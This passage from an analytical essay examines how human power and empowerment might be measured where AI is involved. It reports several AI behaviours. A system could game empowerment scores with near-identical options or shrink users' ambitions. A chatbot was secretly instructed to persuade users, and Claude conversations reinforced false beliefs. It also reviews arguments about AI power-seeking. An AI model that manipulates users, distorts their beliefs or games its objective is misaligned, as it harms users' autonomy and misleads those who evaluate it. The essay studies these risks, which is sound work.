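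This score of zero is surprising, because her choice of coin determines which two outcomes are possible, giving her an empowerment of 1 bit. On Heitzig and Potham's formula her score is 2 − ζ bits, so it is zero only because they set ζ to 2. They defend that value partly by symmetry. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever a person does, setting ζ to 2 makes her score as far below zero as it would be above zero if she had complete control over them. The symmetry is elegant, but it does not show that a choice between gambles is worth no more than no choice.

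The general form of the measure has stronger support because it follows from axioms. Power should not depend on how we label goals, and it should rise if any capability rises. Adding a goal that the person cannot reach should make no difference. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is should not affect which situation gives the person more power. These conditions imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal.

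The exponent and the logarithm come from the remaining axioms. Delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations ranks higher, so each term is a capability raised to some exponent. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, so the exponent must be greater than 1. If a person takes part in two unrelated activities, her total power should be the sum of her power in each, which gives the logarithm.

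By this measure, Ana's power rose from 2 bits to 4 when the assistant increased the kinds of project she could complete from 4 to 16. Her provider's power rose from 6 bits to 10, so its lead over her grew from 4 bits to 6.

POWER gives the opposite result. If each kind of project is a state with a random reward between 0 and 1, Ana's score rises from 4/5 to 16/17 and the provider's from 64/65 to 1,024/1,025. The gap shrinks from about 0.18 to 0.06 because POWER depends on how good the best available option is likely to be, which hardly improves once an agent has a few dozen options. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends instead on how many times the number of options has doubled. Both measures formalize the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, but the assistant widens the gap by Heitzig and Potham's measure and narrows it by POWER.

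Using a realistic model of human behaviour also matters. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative. With 19 options, she would get the one she wanted about half the time, and her power by Heitzig and Potham's measure would be 2.4 bits. With 100 options, she would make so many mistakes that her power would fall to 1.5 bits. An AI system that maximised her empowerment would offer her as many options as possible, but one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at about 19.

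One test of the approach used a small simulated world where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot had no information about her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can help someone by increasing the number of goals she can reach, at least in a very simple environment with an obvious obstacle.

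### Adding up the power of different people

An AI system that affects many people needs some way to weigh one person's power against another's. Simply adding their bits would allow it to strip one person of power in order to give more to somebody else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses this formula for the total, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is now over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much priority the least powerful receive. Because 2^(−ξI) shrinks as a person's power grows, very powerful people hardly affect the result.

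If two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them then loses their last choice between two options and falls to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P falls below 0 however much the other gains. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and connect it with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

The formula limits trade-offs between people, but it does not penalise a widening gap if everyone gains. If we treat Ana's provider as a second person, P rises from about 1.9 bits to 4.0 when she starts using the assistant, even though the provider gains twice as many bits as she does. Heitzig and Potham note that they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power. If the provider could withdraw the assistant but was certain never to do so, Ana would still have 4 bits.

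### Which goals count, and how much

Any measure that counts goals depends on where one goal ends and the next begins. If we divide each of Ana's kinds of project into ten, her power rises by 3.3 bits although she can do nothing new. If we divide everything equally, her gain from the assistant is still 2 bits, because the division adds the same amount to her power with and without the assistant.

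Uneven divisions distort the measure more, because the same help from the assistant can then count as a large gain or a small one. Suppose we know a lot about the 12 kinds of project that the assistant made possible, so we divide only those, into ten goals each. Ana then goes from 4 attainable goals to 124, a gain of about 5 bits. If we instead divide only the 4 kinds she could already do, she goes from 40 to 52, a gain of about 0.4 bits.

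Weighting goals equally causes a separate problem. Imagine a man loses the ability to visit his daughter but gains the ability to set either of two new ringtones. He can reach one more goal than before, so by this measure he has more power. Vital goals often receive extra weight indirectly, because someone who loses access to food or medicine will soon be unable to achieve much else. But visiting his daughter may matter more to the man than most other goals on the list without helping him achieve any of them.

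Economists and philosophers had a similar dispute about how to measure freedom. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that counting options is the only way to rank sets of options by freedom of choice that meets three plausible conditions: all sets with one option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which ranks higher. Pattanaik and Xu did not consider counting satisfactory. A traveller who can take a train or a red car seems freer than one who can take a red car or a blue car, but counting ranks them equally.

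In his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom*, the philosopher Ian Carter argued that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things one is free to do, so a measure of overall freedom should count options without weighting them by importance. To avoid dividing actions arbitrarily, he proposed measuring them by their extent in space and time. This helps with freedom of movement but would not work well for goals. Signing a contract takes less movement than crossing a room, but it usually matters more to what a person can achieve.

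Carter's point about value also applies to power, but it supports giving every goal some weight, not equal weight.

Heitzig and Potham recognise both problems. To address the first, they suggest treating every possible state of the world, or every possible course of events, as a goal, so nobody has to draw up a separate list. The result then depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world, and they list the choice of detail among the things that could go wrong. A very detailed model would also count every arrangement of Robinson's pebbles as a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

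They suggest replacing the plain sum with an average that gives more weight to goals a person is likely to have, with weights the AI could update as it learned about her. This would probably solve the ringtone problem, but it would also move the measure back towards the actual-goals version, which undervalues abilities that people are unlikely to use.

The measures can still be useful despite these difficulties. If Ana keeps every ability she had and gains others, her power has risen on any reasonable list of goals. But when she gains some abilities and loses others, as she did when her own skills faded, whether her power has risen depends on which abilities count and how much.

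### What power-seeking theorems leave open

Researchers have used theorems like Turner and colleagues' to argue that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power at humanity's expense. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the theorems give this conclusion little support. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Proving that power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent would pursue it, let alone disempower humanity to get it.

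He also objects to the use of shuffled rewards, because the people who build an AI system do not choose its goals by shuffling. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful behaviour. They may be right, but their theorems do not establish this claim about engineering.

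Tarsney also says he has not shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now compares an AI's choice to that of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, but also on how happy she is in her job, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is therefore persuasive, but it does not show that AI systems will refrain from seeking power.

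Thorstad also objects to how Turner and colleagues count options. Their argument about shutdown relies on representing it as a single state, which offers fewer options than staying active. He proposes replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

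Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. But they would then need to judge which differences matter, and the number of states would no longer settle the question. If they instead accept that agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless.

Thorstad's other doubts are mostly about prediction, so they matter less for measuring how much power people have. The Dreamland problem matters for both. If a company rewarded an AI system for increasing its users' measured power, the system could raise their scores by offering them dozens of nearly identical settings.

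## Getting what one wants without having power

People can get everything they want without being able to do much. Others may happen to want the same things and bring them about for their own reasons, which is a matter of luck, as analysed in Brian Barry's 1980 essay *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*. People may also have stopped wanting whatever they cannot get. Someone who judges AI by whether its users end up satisfied would mistake both situations for power.

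### Luck and decisiveness

Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try. Success is the probability of getting what you want from whatever cause, so the three are related by a simple equation:

success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose you belong to a committee of five that decides by majority vote. If you stay away and the other four tie, they toss a coin. Each of them is as likely to take your side as to oppose it, so there are 16 equally likely ways for them to vote. At least three agree with you in 5 of the 16, and they tie in 6, so your luck, the probability of getting your way without voting, is 5/16 + 3/16 = 8/16. If you vote, you need only two supporters, which you have in 11 of the 16 cases, so your success is 11/16. Your decisiveness is the difference between your success and your luck,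 3/16.

Now suppose each of the others agrees with you with probability 0.9. Your success rises to about 0.996 and your decisiveness falls to about 0.024, because the others rarely tie, even though your vote is the same as before. The table compares you with a chair who can overrule the other four members.

| Member | Chance that each colleague agrees | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
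| You | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.688 |
| You | 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.024 | 0.996 |
| You | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.052 |
| Chair | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Chair | 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 1 |
| Chair | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 1 |

Among like-minded colleagues, you and the chair have nearly the same success and decisiveness. When colleagues disagree, the chair still wins every time, while you lose about 19 times out of 20.

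This is why Barry does not equate power with decisiveness in any one situation. Lukes and Haglund quote him as saying that people have more power the more opposition they can overcome. He argues that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

The possible-goals version of the definition handles luck fairly well, as the case of the farmer who wanted rain showed. If passing a proposal and defeating it are the two possible goals, the chair has 1 bit of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, and you have about 0 bits whether your colleagues are evenly divided or nearly all on your side. With the actual-goals version, it is much easier to mistake luck for power, especially if someone measures power by how often people get what they want.

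### Systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to whole groups. Some groups regularly get what they want without doing anything, because of their position in society. Dowding calls this systematic luck, and his main example is capitalists. Politicians who soon face an election will not try to replace capitalism, because the harm would come before the benefits. Capitalists therefore keep a system that suits them without having to defend it. They may also be powerful, but Dowding thinks that is a separate question, which depends on whether they could respond if somebody challenged their interests.

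Like Lukes, he warns against assuming that someone always causes powerlessness. A group may fail because of a collective action problem, in which all the members would gain by acting together but each is tempted to leave the effort to the rest.

Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists can constrain a government without responding to challenges or even noticing them. They only have to keep investing where they expect a profit, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the results. If events suit someone's interests once, that may be luck, as when a person wins a lottery. But Lukes and Haglund find it implausible that luck explains why events suit the same interests for generations.

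Their main objection is that talk of luck depoliticises inequality by removing it from the realm of "human action, laws and institutions". Scandinavian countries also have capitalists, but political choices have made their income distribution and welfare provision different from those elsewhere. Other people can also be partly responsible for collective action problems. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law gives them little protection against being fired for trying, and because companies can prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money.

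Barry himself disagreed with Dowding about capitalists. Dowding accepts that voters collectively have power over governments, and in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (Barry, 2003), Barry sees no plausible way to accept this while denying that capitalists collectively have such power. He considers voters' power the more doubtful of the two. The comparison is a good one because most voters never threaten a politician or coordinate with one another, yet politicians adjust to what they expect voters to do, much as they adjust to what they expect investors to do.

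Dowding answers by distinguishing the power of individuals from the power of groups. In an interview with New Philosopher, he describes voters who are always in the majority. They might be powerful as a group, but each has only one vote, like the people who always lose, and is lucky that so many others share the same preferences. In his reply to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (Dowding, 2021), he continues to connect powerlessness with collective action problems. By distinguishing individuals from groups, Dowding concedes much of what Barry wanted, since capitalists can then be powerful as a class even if no single capitalist is.

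The charge of depoliticising inequality is also weaker than it looks. In an essay on luck and responsibility, Dowding argues that luck depends on how a society distributes rewards, and that the state should focus on reducing inequality between classes. People can change a reward structure through politics, so calling an advantage lucky does not imply that they should accept it. Still, Lukes and Haglund are right that the word "luck" explains very little. Once we know that a group is systematically lucky, we still have to find out who made the rules that favour it and who keeps them in place.

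### Sharing an AI developer's aims

A teacher might want a chatbot that gives pupils hints instead of finished essays, and a developer might already have decided to build one because schools will pay for it. The teacher gets what she wants, but she would have got it without asking. If the developer later finds that finished essays attract more subscribers, it will change the chatbot, and she can do little except stop using it.

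Her luck is probably systematic. A company that sells to large markets has commercial reasons to want what people in those markets want, so an English-speaking teacher in a rich country will tend to be luckier than one who teaches in a language with few speakers. Teachers might have some power together if enough schools could agree to cancel their contracts at once. That depends on how well they can organise, which a count of satisfied teachers would not measure. Looking at who prevailed when users and the developer wanted different things would be more informative.

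Ana's position is less clear, because she does the work herself instead of waiting for her wishes to come true. Dowding defines power more strictly, as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the possible worlds that differ from this one only in what other people prefer. In some of those worlds, the provider prefers to withdraw the assistant, and Ana can complete only 2 kinds of project instead of 16. By this definition, she has less power than her current abilities suggest.

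Few abilities would survive every possible change in what other people want. A man can buy bread only because somebody is willing to sell it to him, but it would be odd to call him powerless for that reason. Anyone who uses Dowding's definition therefore has to decide which changes are likely or serious enough to consider.

### Wants that shrink to fit

People can also get what they want more often by wanting less. Suppose a woman wants ten things and can get five of them. If she stops wanting the other five, her success rate rises from 50% to 100%, though she has gained no new abilities.

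The philosopher Isaiah Berlin met this problem in a 1958 lecture, where he defined freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He later realised that, on this definition, a person could become freer by giving up desires. He revised it by comparing options to doors and making freedom depend on how many are open, not on which ones a person wants to go through. Braham makes a similar point about power with the example of a slave whose preferences always match his master's. The slave always gets what he wants, but he may have no power at all.

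The social theorist Jon Elster studied how such changes happen in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A want that has adjusted to the available options is called an adaptive preference. Elster distinguished this adjustment, which happens without the person noticing, from that of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. It also differs from an ordinary change of taste. If the fox still refused the grapes once they were within reach, we would have reason to believe he disliked grapes.

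In his work on poverty, Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have lived in deprivation for a long time may hope for little and report that they are content. One of his examples is a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which far fewer widows than widowers described themselves as in poor health. Sen thought the widows reported poor health less often because they had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier. He considered such reports a poor guide to how well people are doing, which is one reason he preferred to assess people's capabilities.

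### Lukes's three dimensions

An adaptive preference can arise without anyone causing it, and Lukes and Haglund note that Elster denied power could produce one. Lukes thinks it can. He developed this view by criticising two earlier ways of studying power, and he calls the result a three-dimensional account.

Researchers who take the one-dimensional approach to power look at who wins open conflicts. Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, is the classic example. He examined important local decisions to see whose preferences prevailed, and concluded that the city had no ruling elite because different groups won on different issues.

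In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method covers only the issues that come up for decision. It misses the power of a group that can keep a complaint off the agenda and so never has to defeat it. Bachrach and Baratz added this control of the agenda as a second dimension of power.

Lukes argued that both approaches assume that the losers have grievances, whether or not anyone hears them. His third dimension of power is the power to prevent grievances by shaping what people believe and want. The powerful need not intend this. Officials, employers and parents can pass on the idea that an arrangement is natural without asking whom it benefits.

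Lukes and Haglund use John Gaventa's study of miners in the Appalachian mountains to show how the three forms of power can follow one another. The mine owners first won open conflicts, then used their position to control the agenda, and eventually could count on the miners to comply without visible disagreement. Someone who arrived at that point and asked the miners what they wanted might have concluded that the owners were lucky to have such agreeable workers. Lukes and Haglund object that theories of luck rely on snapshots of this kind.

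Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, shows how hard it can be to choose between the two explanations. US Steel dominated the town and polluted its air, and residents may have feared that clean-air rules would cost them their jobs. Dowding considers this a collective action problem, because the residents could have had both jobs and clean air if the whole country had adopted the same rules. Lukes and Haglund accept that the residents lacked this opportunity, but they think a full explanation must also cover whether the residents lacked it because of someone's power.

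A chatbot could affect people in all three ways. If a tenant asked about a rent increase, it could argue against going to a tribunal or leave the tribunal out of its list of options. Over many conversations, it could also encourage tenants to see large increases as unavoidable. If tenants then wanted only what their landlords were willing to give, anyone who did not know how this had come about would think it was luck.

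### Which versions of the definition survive

The contented slave is a decisive objection to the actual-goals version, which implies that a master who talks his slave out of wanting to leave has made the slave more powerful. An AI system that aimed to increase its users' power in this sense could do so by lowering their ambitions.

The possible-goals version avoids this result. The slave does not want to leave, but if he did, his master would stop him, so he lacks the power to leave. Morriss's outcomes version gives the same answer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the goals a person is likely to have. This would partly bring the result back, because talking someone out of a goal would also reduce its weight.

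Counting possible goals does not help when a person's ability to form goals has been damaged. A woman's family might bring her up never to consider leaving her village, even though a bus runs every day, she has the fare, and nobody would stop her. She passes Goldman's test, because she would leave if she wanted to. She also has as much power to leave as her brother, who has the same fare and thinks about leaving constantly. But her upbringing has damaged her ability to want to leave, and the test covers only what would happen if she wanted to.

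Braham and Holler's exception for phobias applies to her only if she could not bring herself to get on the bus under any circumstances, and she probably could if she ever seriously considered it.

One could add a separate requirement that people be able to learn about alternatives, take them seriously and revise their goals. This seems to me the right kind of repair, but it is a substantial one, because everyone is ignorant of countless possible goals. A fisherman who has never heard of chess has not lost any power worth worrying about. To tell his case from the woman's, we need to know how each would respond to new information and whether anyone benefits from withholding it.

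### How much can AI change what people want?

Experiments have begun to measure how far chatbots can move people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

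The AI models beat every group. They moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. In a separate study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

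Changing someone's mind does not necessarily reduce her power. If she learns something true, she may be better able to pursue her aims. But the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

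When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These participants had agreed to discuss a political topic, which people rarely do with a chatbot in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a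 normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the arguments, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing mention probably persuades only weakly. People in the covert group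 were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

The two experiments are consistent, because AI can be very persuasive in a conversation devoted to persuasion, but a provider that wants to avoid notice has few chances to hold one. The results are good evidence against the fear that a secret instruction could quickly change what millions of people want. They are weaker evidence about Lukes's third dimension, because the miners' acquiescence took far longer than eight weeks to develop. Velez and colleagues also used deliberately restrained instructions and did not train the model to be persuasive. They tested the effect of a chatbot adding arguments, not leaving options out, which would be harder for users to notice.

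### Real interests and paternalism

The claim that power has shaped people's wants against their interests requires some idea of what those interests are. Critics of Lukes object that this invites paternalism. Someone who claims to know other people's "real" interests can dismiss whatever they say they want, and may feel entitled to overrule them for their own good. Berlin had warned of this in his 1958 lecture, describing rulers who coerce people in the name of their true selves.

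An example that Lukes and Haglund use with approval shows why the objection has force. The journalist Thomas Frank described working-class voters in Kansas who supported politicians whose policies damaged their livelihoods, and he thought they had been misled about their interests. But some of them may have knowingly accepted the economic cost because they cared more about religion or abortion, just as many wealthy people knowingly vote for higher taxes on themselves. If so, an observer who calls these Kansas voters deceived has replaced their priorities with his own.

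Frank also makes a claim that is much easier to defend. Republicans often presented estate tax repeal as a way to help small farmers, though farms made up only a tiny share of the assets taxed. A voter who supported repeal to save family farms was mistaken by her own standards. Dowding allows for objective interests of this kind. In his example, a person opposes nuclear power because experts told him it is dangerous and expensive. If the experts are wrong, his opposition works against his desire for safe, cheap electricity, and we can say so without questioning that desire.

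This reply works for false beliefs but not for wants that have adapted more deeply. The woman in the village may have no false beliefs about the bus. In cases like hers, we have to consider how the want arose and whether it would survive if she had other options and knew about them. Lukes and Haglund admit that it is hard to tell when people's wants are their own, but add that treating every want as a given preference only avoids the question.

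Observers can also be wrong about whether people's wants have adapted. The anthropologist James Scott argued that subordinate people often pretend to accept their position while resisting it out of sight. A slave who seems contented may be hiding discontent to avoid punishment.

The risk of paternalism is a good reason to be cautious about remedies, but it does not mean the diagnosis is always wrong. Someone who suspects that the woman's upbringing has narrowed her goals can tell her about life elsewhere and let her decide whether to stay.

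### Signs of distortion in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* tries to avoid the problem of real interests by judging people's choices against their own values. Its researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team used AI models to classify the conversations, and checked the classifications against human ratings on a smaller set.

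A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she did afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* therefore mainly measures the potential for disempowerment, which it divides into three categories:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may lead a user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that strangers are conspiring against him.
- **Value judgment distortion:** a user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
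- **Action distortion:** a user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant has written.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential in the other two categories was less common, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

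About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment had to wait for a subject that most people seldom raised, but people bring their personal problems to an assistant themselves. The assistant therefore has many more opportunities to influence them, whether or not anyone intends it to.

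The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying the words were not their own. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret something may never return to the conversation to say so. The figures also come from one company's product and from classifiers that sometimes make mistakes.

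A test based on regret relies on the user's own judgement, so it largely avoids the charge of paternalism. But it can only detect distortions that people come to recognise, so it would miss the contented slave. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but that may be only because people whose values have shifted do not notice.

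Approval is even less reliable. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Interactions in which users had actually adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, but those in which users had acted against their values were rated well below it. Companies use such ratings to train preference models, which predict the responses people will like and help shape an assistant's behaviour. When the researchers used a standard preference model to choose among Claude's answers to 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

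## Power as control over other people

When an AI assistant leads a man to believe that strangers are conspiring against him, or writes the message he sends to his partner, he loses some control over his own life and somebody or something else gains influence over it. Many political theorists think power is this kind of influence, but their best-known definitions differ. One is about having more than others, another is about prevailing over them, and a third is about getting them to act.

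### Hobbes, Weber and Dahl

In 1640 Hobbes wrote that power is only the excess of one man's power over another's. In *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, Sandra Field (2014) illustrates this with two people racing for an apple. The faster one gets it, and the other gains nothing from his speed, however fast he is.

Field doubts that Hobbes consistently used "power" to mean an excess over other people's power. In the same book he calls people equal in power, and equals would have no power if it were only an excess. She concludes that what people's powers achieve depends on how they compare with others', but that this comparison is not part of his concept of power. Defining power as an excess also fits rivals better than friends, whose abilities add up instead of cancelling out. Nor does having more power in this sense always bring control over others, since a runner who wins a race gains no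 control over the slower one.

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. *The four dimensions of power* (2020) quotes his further point that the basis of this probability does not matter, so an army, wealth and charm can all give a person power. The translation on Domhoff's website, Who Rules America, uses the phrase "even against the resistance of others", which suggests that a person can have power when nobody resists, as long as they would prevail if somebody did.

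Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, they will, but they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off the road they were following does have power over them. Dahl measured the amount of power, M, as a difference between two probabilities:

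M = P(B does x if A acts) − P(B does x if A does not act)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Barry's decisiveness is also an increase in probability, but it concerns whether a person gets what she wants, while M concerns what somebody else does.

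Control is no easier to add up than ability. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday exam almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to decide who had more power, because the two cases differed in the kind of response, the number of people and how much the probability of the response changed. Russell had the same trouble comparing his two artists.

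### Coaches, threats and offers

None of these definitions requires control to harm the person under it. Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable coach, who has power over her players and uses it for their benefit. If she can make them run drills they would rather skip, and bench them if they refuse, she satisfies both Weber's definition and Dahl's, even though the players may end up able to do more than before.

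Lukes, by contrast, wrote in 1974 that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By this definition the coach exercises no power, which is hard to believe because the coach decides how a whole team spends its afternoons. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, which adopts Allen's account, more plausibly treats unjust power-over as a special case.

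Dahl's measure does not distinguish threats from offers. Suppose he had promised Jones a top mark for reading the book, and this had also raised the chance of Jones reading it to 99%. M would again be 0.98. But the threat removes Jones's option to skip the book and still pass, while the offer keeps that option and adds a new way to get a top mark. The goal-based definition does better here, because Jones can reach fewer goals under the threat and more under the offer.

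The offer still gives the teacher more control over what Jones does, even though Jones can now do more. A company that offers people a useful AI service on its own terms is in much the same position as the teacher.

But not every bargain seems to involve power over others. By Dahl's formula, a customer has power over a car dealer because she gets him to hand over a car he would otherwise have kept. Dowding uses a narrower concept, "social power", which Lukes and Haglund quote as the ability deliberately to change other people's incentive structure to help bring about outcomes. Morriss also wants to define power-over more narrowly. A highway robber changes his victim's incentives, a customer who pays a price the dealer would have accepted from anybody does not, and a very good haggler is somewhere in between.

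People can also influence others in ways they don't want. Dahl imagines that whenever he asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming instead, though he would have stayed home if Dahl had not asked. M is then −1, which Dahl calls negative power. He notes that M does not depend on what A intended. Abizadeh describes a would-be leader who orders people to march, and they loudly refuse. She caused the refusal, but Abizadeh denies that she exercised power, because she did not want them to refuse.

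The better answer depends on why we are asking. Someone looking for an ally wants to know who can get results, and the would-be leader can't. But someone judging how a society treats its members also needs to know about unintended influence. A social media company may never have wanted to make its users angrier, but it still designs the feed they are subject to and could change it.

Abizadeh also criticises the phrase "would not otherwise do". In one of his cases, three assassins push a car off a cliff when any two could have managed it. Similarly, suppose three supervisors tell a clerk to work on Saturday when any two would have been enough. Given what the other two did, M is 0 for each supervisor, yet together they made her work. Abizadeh solves this by treating each participant as a partial cause who exercises power together with the others.

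### Is control a kind of ability?

Power-over is arguably a kind of power-to. If a manager can get a clerk to work on Saturday, she can bring about the outcome that the clerk works on Saturday. Allen, Lukes and Braham all take this view.

Abizadeh agrees that power is a relation between an agent and outcomes, and adds that not all social power is power over somebody. He thinks many theorists have missed this because, like Weber, they confuse power over a person with the ability to get something done despite that person's resistance. A town can build a playground despite a neighbour's lawsuit without getting the neighbour to do anything, and a conductor can get an orchestra to slow down even though no player resists.

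The political theorist Hannah Arendt went furthest in separating power from resistance. She defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert", and thought it vanished when people dispersed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that her definition excludes imposing one's will on others, which is what Weber meant by power.

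Abizadeh combines the two ideas by defining an agent's social power, in a given social structure, as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people, despite the resistance of others. Either group can be empty. He also holds that power-over and power-with can each be the basis of the other. Strikers, for example, gain power over an employer by acting together, and an officer's power over soldiers helps them act as one army.

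This formula is useful in Ana's case because applying it requires specifying who is helping her. On Weber's definition, only 2 of her 16 kinds of project would count as her power in relation to the provider, because she could complete only those if it resisted. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only the 16 omits that the other 14 depend on the provider's cooperation.

In *Partners and Patients*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) objects that Abizadeh's formula makes all of an agent's power social. If the formula doesn't require anyone to assist or resist, even a woman lifting a stone in her own garden has social power. Abizadeh later accepted something close to this, noting that in a society even the power to lift boulders depends partly on other people not being inclined to stop you.

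Kolodny would instead define social power without reference to resistance, as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some people ("partners"), thereby affecting others ("patients").

The revision helps when people don't resist. A list of people who resist might omit a contented slave, but he is clearly a patient. So are tenants who don't know that their landlord uses software to set their rent. The disadvantage is that almost everything people do affects somebody. To judge an agent's power over its patients, we would also have to know how much the agent affects them and what they could do about it.

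Pamela Pansardi argues that power-to and power-over describe the same social facts and are aspects of a single concept. Theorists usually assume that power-over is a relation between people while power-to belongs to one person. But Barry and Dowding, for example, judge a person's power to get an outcome by whether she would still get it if other people's preferences were different. To pass that test, she must be able to override their preferences, which amounts to having power over them.

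Morriss still regards power as an ability, but he welcomes Pansardi's reminder of how much people rely on one another. He mentions an Irish property developer who argued that the state could not seize his palatial house because he had built it himself, and wishes Pansardi had been there to correct him.

Even if Pansardi is correct, we need both descriptions. "Ana can complete 16 kinds of project" and "the provider can decide whether Ana completes 14 of them" describe the same arrangement, but a survey that recorded only the first would, though accurate, omit the provider's control over her.

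### Gaining ability while falling behind

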